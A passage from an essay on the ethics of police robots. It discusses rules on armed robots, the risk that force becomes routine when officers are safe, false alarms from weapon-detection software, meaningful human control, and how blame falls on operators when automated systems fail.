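| Makers' pledge | Main test | Not addressed | Makes no difference | The maker, through its sales |
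| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons only | Can exempt a system from senior review | Main test | Senior officials approve systems; commanders direct their use |
| ICRC's treaty proposal | Autonomous weapons only | People: banned | Main test | Approval can't lift the ban |

Rules about which weapons a robot may carry are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can see what is mounted on it. But they are a poor guide to danger, because the same disruptor can be harmless in an empty car park and lethal in a closet. Rules about what police may target reflect the danger more closely, but applying them depends on what police say they were aiming at and whether they knew who was behind it. Naming the person who authorises force makes that person accountable but doesn't ensure that they know enough to decide.

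None of these rules directly covers an unarmed robot whose software labels a phone as a gun. In California the robot would need approval, but the software might not. H.5444, the pledge, the directive and the proposed treaty wouldn't apply because the robot is unarmed, even if officers shot the person holding the phone. A city could close much of this gap by requiring separate approval for software that identifies people or weapons, and a public record of each error the software makes.

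## Ethical arguments: what changes when a machine makes part of the decision

Most rules for police robots concern what a robot carries, what police aim it at or who authorizes its use. Philosophers, engineers and campaigners have argued about the more basic question of whether using a robot changes the reasons that can justify force. With a remotely driven robot, the argument is mostly about the operator's safety. When software handles some of the observation or steering, the argument is also about what the operator can know and who deserves the blame when something goes wrong.

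### The robot as a tool

The simplest position is that a remotely driven robot raises no new moral problem. It assumes that whether force is justified depends on what the person using it intends, knows and causes, whichever instrument they choose, and that a person still makes every decision when a robot is teleoperated. Red Whittaker, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took this view after Dallas, telling Scientific American that using the robot was "not different whatsoever from pulling a trigger or throwing a grenade". 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes the philosopher Bradley Strawser making a similar point about military drones, which he calls "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving fighters further from their enemies. On this view, if artillery crews do nothing wrong by firing from a distance, drone pilots don't either.

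But under the first premise, the justification depends partly on what the person using force knows, and a robot changes what that person can know. An officer watching a man through a rifle scope sees him put his gun down as he does it. A robot's operator may see it half a second later, or not at all if the camera is pointing at the man's chest. A robot also changes the alternatives, because a team with a robot in a corridor can usually stop it, while an officer who meets a gunman there may have a pistol and one second to act. Someone who accepts both premises can therefore still conclude that killing by robot is often harder to justify than shooting.

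A defender of the tool argument can reply that telescopic sights changed these things too, and nobody wrote a new ethics for them. That seems right. The old principles still apply, but applying them to different facts can lead to a different answer.

The tool argument is strongest on responsibility, since an operator who drives a bomb up to someone can hardly blame the robot. It gets weaker when software contributes to the decision. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence, was glad that a human was still in the loop in Dallas, but he warned that replacing that human with a computer would be "only a small step". Software can cause trouble for the second premise even without replacing the operator. If it labels a man on the screen as armed, the operator has to decide whether to believe the label, a judgment that a tool such as a grenade never requires.

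### Killing without danger to the officer

Police usually defend a killing by saying that an officer feared for his life. Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of robotics at The New School in New York, points out in Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots* that "a robot has no right to self-defense", and asks why it would be justified in using lethal force. The argument is that police may kill only to stop a grave and imminent threat to somebody. Smashing a robot isn't such a threat, and the operator is out of reach, so police have to wait or use other means unless somebody else is in danger.

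The legal theorist Paul Kahn described a related puzzle in war, which he called the paradox of riskless warfare. Simpson (2015) explains that the usual justification for killing enemy soldiers no longer holds when they pose no threat to the side killing them. The stronger side then has to treat them more as police treat suspects. The paradox does not arise for police officers, because they never had a soldier's general permission to kill the other side. An officer who is out of danger cannot appeal to self-defence, but can still appeal to the defence of other people.

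A reasonable objection is that even when the operator is safe, someone else is nearly always in danger. The suspect may have a hostage or a view of the neighbours' windows, and officers still have to hold the cordon while the operator sits in a van. Ron McCarthy, a former Los Angeles SWAT officer, told Scientific American that when someone threatens to kill, "we don't gamble on police officer's lives".

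Even so, police with a robot have more to explain. They should be able to identify who is likely to be hurt and say why the harm would come before a slower method could work. "He's armed and won't come out" is not enough, because it doesn't identify anyone he is about to harm. This ethical standard is stricter than the legal one in American courts, which ask whether the force was objectively reasonable.

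Remote operation can also give police more time. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, argues that an operator who is away from the scene feels no pressure to shoot before being shot, which should calm the situation. It adds that a robot able to deliver a lethal attack could normally deliver tear gas, knockout gas or a stun grenade instead. This is too optimistic about gas. Sedating gas killed hostages in the Moscow theatre siege, and a man with a hostage may take the first whiff of tear gas as the start of an assault. But the robot can also be used for milder tasks, such as watching the door while negotiators talk.

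Waiting requires overtime and street closures, and it exhausts officers. In Mic's *Police Robots Could Save Black Lives and Blue Lives*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach worries that police might kill a hostage-taker to avoid the expense of waiting him out. Few commanders would defend that openly, but after 14 hours one might, with some justification, count his officers' exhaustion as a danger.

### Will safe force become common force?

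If danger to officers is one of the main restraints on police, a robot that removes the danger also removes that restraint, while the harm to the suspect stays the same. Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, called over-use the ACLU's biggest concern about armed robots. The Future of Life Institute commentary that found no special legal difficulty in the Dallas bombing also raises the concern that police would be tempted to use robots in less exceptional cases. In Stanford CIS's *When Police Use Robots to Kill People*, Asaro predicts the same for cases less "cut and dry" than Dallas. The Policing Project, which proposes rules for police technology, adds a psychological reason, that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them.

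The main objection is that danger also causes force, because frightened officers shoot. Taking officers out of danger could therefore reduce force in each standoff, but it could also lead to more standoffs by making it easier to send a SWAT team. Suppose a department uses force in 10 of its 100 standoffs a year, and robots cut the rate to 6 in 100. If the number of standoffs rises to 150, the department will use force 9 times, which is still fewer than before. At 200 standoffs it will use force 12 times, which is more, and the break-even point is about 167. A department that published only its rate of force per standoff would appear to have improved in both cases.

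The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Mic that police have a great incentive to use the technology properly, because the last thing they want is to kill the wrong person with a robot. That incentive is probably strong for killings, but it is much weaker for using a canister of gas or pinning a man under a robot's tracks, which the press treated as comedy when it happened in Lubbock.

There are historical precedents for both sides. Atherton points out that after Philadelphia police bombed the MOVE house from a helicopter in 1985, other departments kept buying helicopters but didn't use them as bombers. By contrast, Asaro says that police created SWAT teams for bank robberies and armed riots and now use them mostly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. Publicity may explain the difference, since the MOVE fire also burned 65 nearby houses, while a drug raid rarely makes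 the news. If so, using robots to release gas and break down doors will become common long before using them to kill does. The Policing Project says that American police have not used lethal force by robot since Dallas, which fits this explanation but also fits the simpler one that such standoffs are rare.

Because departments buy robots in different years, researchers could get better evidence by comparing those that have just bought one with similar departments that haven't yet. They would need records of every barricade call for several years before and after the purchase, including the alleged crime, whether a SWAT team went, how long police waited, and all force used, by any means. If Stanley and Asaro are right, the departments with robots should start using force over less serious crimes. If the calming effect is stronger, those departments should wait longer and use less force at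 calls of the same seriousness.

Measuring the effect of the screen would require a separate experiment with three groups of officers. One group would face a role player who can hit them with painful training rounds, another would face him from behind a bulletproof barrier, and the third would see him through a robot's camera. The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of being safe, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of seeing a person on a screen. An experiment that compared only an officer in the room with an operator in a van could not separate the two effects.

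### A bomb, a door and a knife

The ethics of letting software use force on an object depend on who else may be harmed and how well anyone knows that. Many people who would never let software use force on a person might let it use force on objects, because nobody has to weigh an object's life. That boundary is safe for some bomb disposal, but a target being an object is not enough to make autonomous force safe.

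Suppose officers have just walked the cordon around a suspected bomb in an empty car park. Software may well aim the disruptor better than a tired technician, and the mistake most likely to kill somebody would be wrongly believing the cordon is clear. It is sensible to let software do as much of the aiming as tests support and have a person check the cordon and give the command to fire, which adds a few seconds.

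A door with a hostage behind it is an easier target because it has a standard shape and doesn't move. Software could probably place a breaching tool on it very accurately, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to breach. Suppose the team puts the chance that someone is standing close behind the door at 2 per cent. That figure might come from a camera that showed an empty hallway a minute ago, or from a guess by officers who have seen nothing of the inside. Another look would change little after the camera footage, but if the figure is a guess, sending a small robot through a window could move it to almost 0 or almost 100. A program that receives only the number would treat both cases the same, whereas a commander can ask where the number came from. Even when another look would improve the estimate, the hostage may be safer with a risky breach now than with a careful one in five minutes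 if the man inside has started shooting.

Police cannot clear people away from a knife in a suspect's hand as they can from a bomb. *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (Asaro, 2016) suggests that a robot facing someone with a blunt weapon might grab the weapon, or put itself between the attacker and the people he is threatening, before anyone considers violence. The idea is attractive because a robot can take a blow that would kill an officer. Grabbing a pistol is more dangerous, since the gripper may also close on a finger or the trigger.

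The Policing Project's proposals would rule out much of this. They include a moratorium on all robot force against people, lethal or not, and a rule that a robot shouldn't deliberately touch people without their consent or block their way. The exceptions are for protecting the person in a search and rescue operation and for keeping people away from a hazard. A robot could step between a man with a hammer and his wife only if the hammer counted as a hazard. The Policing Project is strict chiefly because oversight of police is weak and legal protections shield officers from liability. But a rule that could forbid a robot to protect the wife seems too strict.

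### Deciding on a machine's description

Software can effectively determine a decision it isn't authorized to make just by supplying the facts. This is delegated perception, in which the operator still decides but relies on the machine's description of the scene.

Here is an invented example. Software labels the people in a robot's video as armed or unarmed. One person in 10 is armed. The software detects 95 per cent of armed people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of unarmed ones. For every 1,000 people it sees:

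- 100 are armed, and it flags 95 of them.
- 900 are unarmed, and it flags 45 of them.

That makes 140 alerts, of which 45 are false:

45 / 140 ≈ 32%

Nearly one in three of the software's alerts is wrong, because far more of the people it checks are unarmed than armed. A commander who hears that the software is "95 per cent accurate" may assume that only one alert in 20 is wrong.

The proportion of alerts that are false depends on what share of the people in view are armed, even when the software is the same. If half are armed, 5 per cent of alerts are false, but if police are searching a block of flats where one person in 100 is armed, about 84 per cent are false. A department could therefore come to trust the software in standoffs with known gunmen and then trust it just as much in a building where almost everyone is unarmed.

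Developers can make the software flag fewer unarmed people, but it will then miss more armed ones. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 1 per cent of unarmed people and detects 80 per cent of armed ones. Among the same 1,000 people, about 10 per cent of alerts would be false, but the software would miss 20 armed people instead of 5. The stricter setting therefore shifts some of the danger from unarmed people to officers. Asaro asks whether designers should choose such settings. If nobody else does, the division of danger may depend on a default that an engineer chose years before the standoff and that the operator may not know.

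A second alert on the same person would cut the chance of a false alarm from 32 per cent to about 2 only if the software's errors were independent from one video frame to the next. The next frame shows the same phone in the same bad light, so the software will probably repeat its mistake. The operator would learn more by moving the robot to see the man from the side, or by asking him over the loudspeaker to show his hands.

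Software that is wrong this often could still make fewer mistakes than a person. If an operator watching alone would mistake 10 per cent of unarmed people for armed ones, the software in the example would halve the false reports. Because of automation bias, the right comparison is between operators with the software and operators without it. The officers at the door may also not learn that the label came from software, because "the software flagged a gun, but I can't see one" easily becomes "he's armed" by the time it reaches them.

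EFF, a digital rights group, notes that false positives from face recognition, gunshot detectors and number-plate readers already send armed police to places where they may not be needed. It uses this to argue for a ban on arming police robots, whether remotely controlled or automated. The evidence supports a wider worry than the ban addresses, since these errors came from unarmed machines that sent armed officers to the scene.

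### Asaro's case against armed robots, and the case for machines that don't panic

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) extends his objection beyond self-defence and calls on human-robot interaction researchers to stop designing any robot that uses violent or lethal force on humans. He starts from international standards for police, which require force to be necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury, aimed only at the person who poses the threat, proportionate to that threat, and publicly accountable.

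To meet these standards, he argues, a machine would have to recognise intentions as well as objects. Almost anything can serve as a weapon, yet most people carrying a hammer or leaning on a crutch threaten nobody. Police have shot a deaf man for not obeying spoken orders, and a robot could make the same mistake. It would also need to recognise surrender and stop. If it predicts resistance and escalates, it may provoke the suspect into fighting back. A driver caught by a speed camera on her way to the maternity ward can explain herself afterwards, but a killing cannot be reversed on appeal.

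Much of this argument doesn't apply to today's police robots, because a human operator interprets the crutch and the raised hands. Software has also become far better at recognising objects and speech since 2016, so it is now risky to call much of what Asaro describes "nearly impossible", as he did. His points about finality and about nobody being able to hold a robot responsible hold up better, because they don't depend on how accurate the software is.

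The case for automation starts with the failings of human officers. They get frightened, tired and angry, and some treat black suspects worse than white ones. A machine feels no fear, could apply one rule to everybody and could keep a full record of what it did. *Policing Police Robots* suggests that suspects may risk less injury if robots help police to search and arrest people more safely. Asaro accepts that a robot needn't act out of fear, but concludes that it must therefore use much less force than an officer would. He also doubts that it would be fair. He mentions automatic taps that fail to recognise dark-skinned hands, and argues that even an unbiased robot would spend most of its time in poor and minority neighbourhoods if it were sent out on the basis of past police data.

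Distance accounts for most of a remote operator's calm, and autonomy adds little to it. An operator in a van is already safe from the suspect's gun, so letting software fire the weapon wouldn't make him any safer. Software can still help by keeping the robot steady on stairs, watching a door for six hours or pointing out a dark shape that the operator missed. This could prevent panic and error while leaving the decision to use force with the operator.

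A nervous officer endangers the people he meets, while a software flaw in a popular product would recur in every department that bought it. But the maker could correct that flaw everywhere within a week, and no training course has rid all officers of fear that quickly.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers from Delft University of Technology, tried to turn the demand for meaningful human control into something engineers could design for. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it was their own and could respond to good reasons for acting otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the machine as part of that process and arrived at two necessary conditions for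 meaningful human control.

*Tracking* requires the whole system, people and machine together, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons for acting. This includes how it would respond if the facts were different, for example if there were a child in the room. Correct results so far don't show that it would respond as it should. The philosophers describe software that told wolves from huskies in photographs without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves, and so would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

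*Tracing* requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who properly understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it. That person needn't have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Operators likewise have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

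Neither condition gives the operator final authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful control without following its operator's reasons in every situation, provided it sufficiently follows those of other relevant people, such as designers or legislators. Asaro, among others, insists that an operator must make a decision close to the time of each attack. If a robot's software detects a child behind a door and blocks the operator's command to push it, overruling the operator serves human reasons better. This example supports the philosophers' view, but only because everyone agrees that the child should be protected. When a commander wants speed and the hostage's family wants patience, the tracking condition requires the system to follow the relevant reasons but does not specify whose are relevant. The philosophers acknowledge this, and they also accept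 that a system can be under meaningful control and still serve a bad purpose.

### A breach that nobody quite controlled

Suppose a man is holding a woman in a flat, and the commander authorises a robot to force the door. The operator steers while software lines up the ram and helps to push. Everyone agrees that the robot should stop if somebody is close behind the door. As the door starts to give, the operator sees fingers around its edge and pulls the joystick back. The software has calculated a high probability that the goal is to open the door, so its input outweighs the operator's command, as in the blending example from the laboratory section. The door flies open and breaks the woman's arm.

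Tracking has failed, because there was a reason to stop and the operator recognised it, but the ram kept moving. A stop button that cut the power might have fixed this, but it would not prevent a subtler failure. Suppose the software also checks for people, and has learned from its training videos to treat movement as the sign that a room is occupied. It could pass every test with role players who walk about, then report that a room is empty when the woman inside is tied to a chair. Tests would have to include people who keep still.

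Removing the software wouldn't necessarily restore control. If the operator drove the ram by hand and no camera could see past the door, nothing in the operation would respond to the woman's presence either. The police in Dixmont had roughly this problem with a wall rather than a door.

Tracing depends on who understood the machine. The engineers knew how it divided control but may have tested it only on empty rooms. The commander assumed that the operator could stop it. The operator had taken a half-day course and had never needed to override the software. If nobody knew both how the control worked and that police would use it on occupied rooms, the breach fails this condition too. It may then leave what Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, calls a responsibility gap, in which no moral agent is responsible. But that conclusion would excuse the department too easily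 because, like the drunk driver, it made an earlier choice. It put the robot into service without finding out whether the operator could stop it, which he could have tested in a minute by pulling back on the joystick during a practice breach.

In practice, people may well blame the operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when an automated system fails, the public and investigators tend to blame the nearest human, who had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation.

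The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is one of her main cases. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, now flying manually, put the aircraft into a recoverable stall. Many reports focused on the pilots and gave less attention to the controls and the stall warning. Neither pilot could feel through the controls when the other was pushing the opposite way. The warning stopped when the nose was much too high and sounded again when a pilot began to correct it. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of airspeed sensor on other aircraft. In the invented breach, the operator also couldn't feel through the control what else was moving the machine.

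When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly and that the car's automatic braking had been switched off.

Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, for which the press blamed the computer. Those accidents had become public only after months of inquiry, and the technicians could not see the fault on their screens. A police breach is more like the air crash, because it gets immediate publicity and has an operator at the controls. Investigators could truthfully write that the operator was in the loop and failed to stop the ram.

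However, Elish built the idea from cases outside policing, and it doesn't fit the police cases neatly. Nobody seems to have made a scapegoat of the operator in Dallas, Dixmont or Lubbock. In Dallas and Dixmont, officials said the suspect had brought the force on himself. They couldn't say that of an injured hostage, so the operator in the invented breach might be more exposed to blame. Recording both sets of commands, as suggested earlier, would protect him if he had tried to stop. It would also help the woman with the broken arm find out whether her complaint is against the police, the robot's maker or both.
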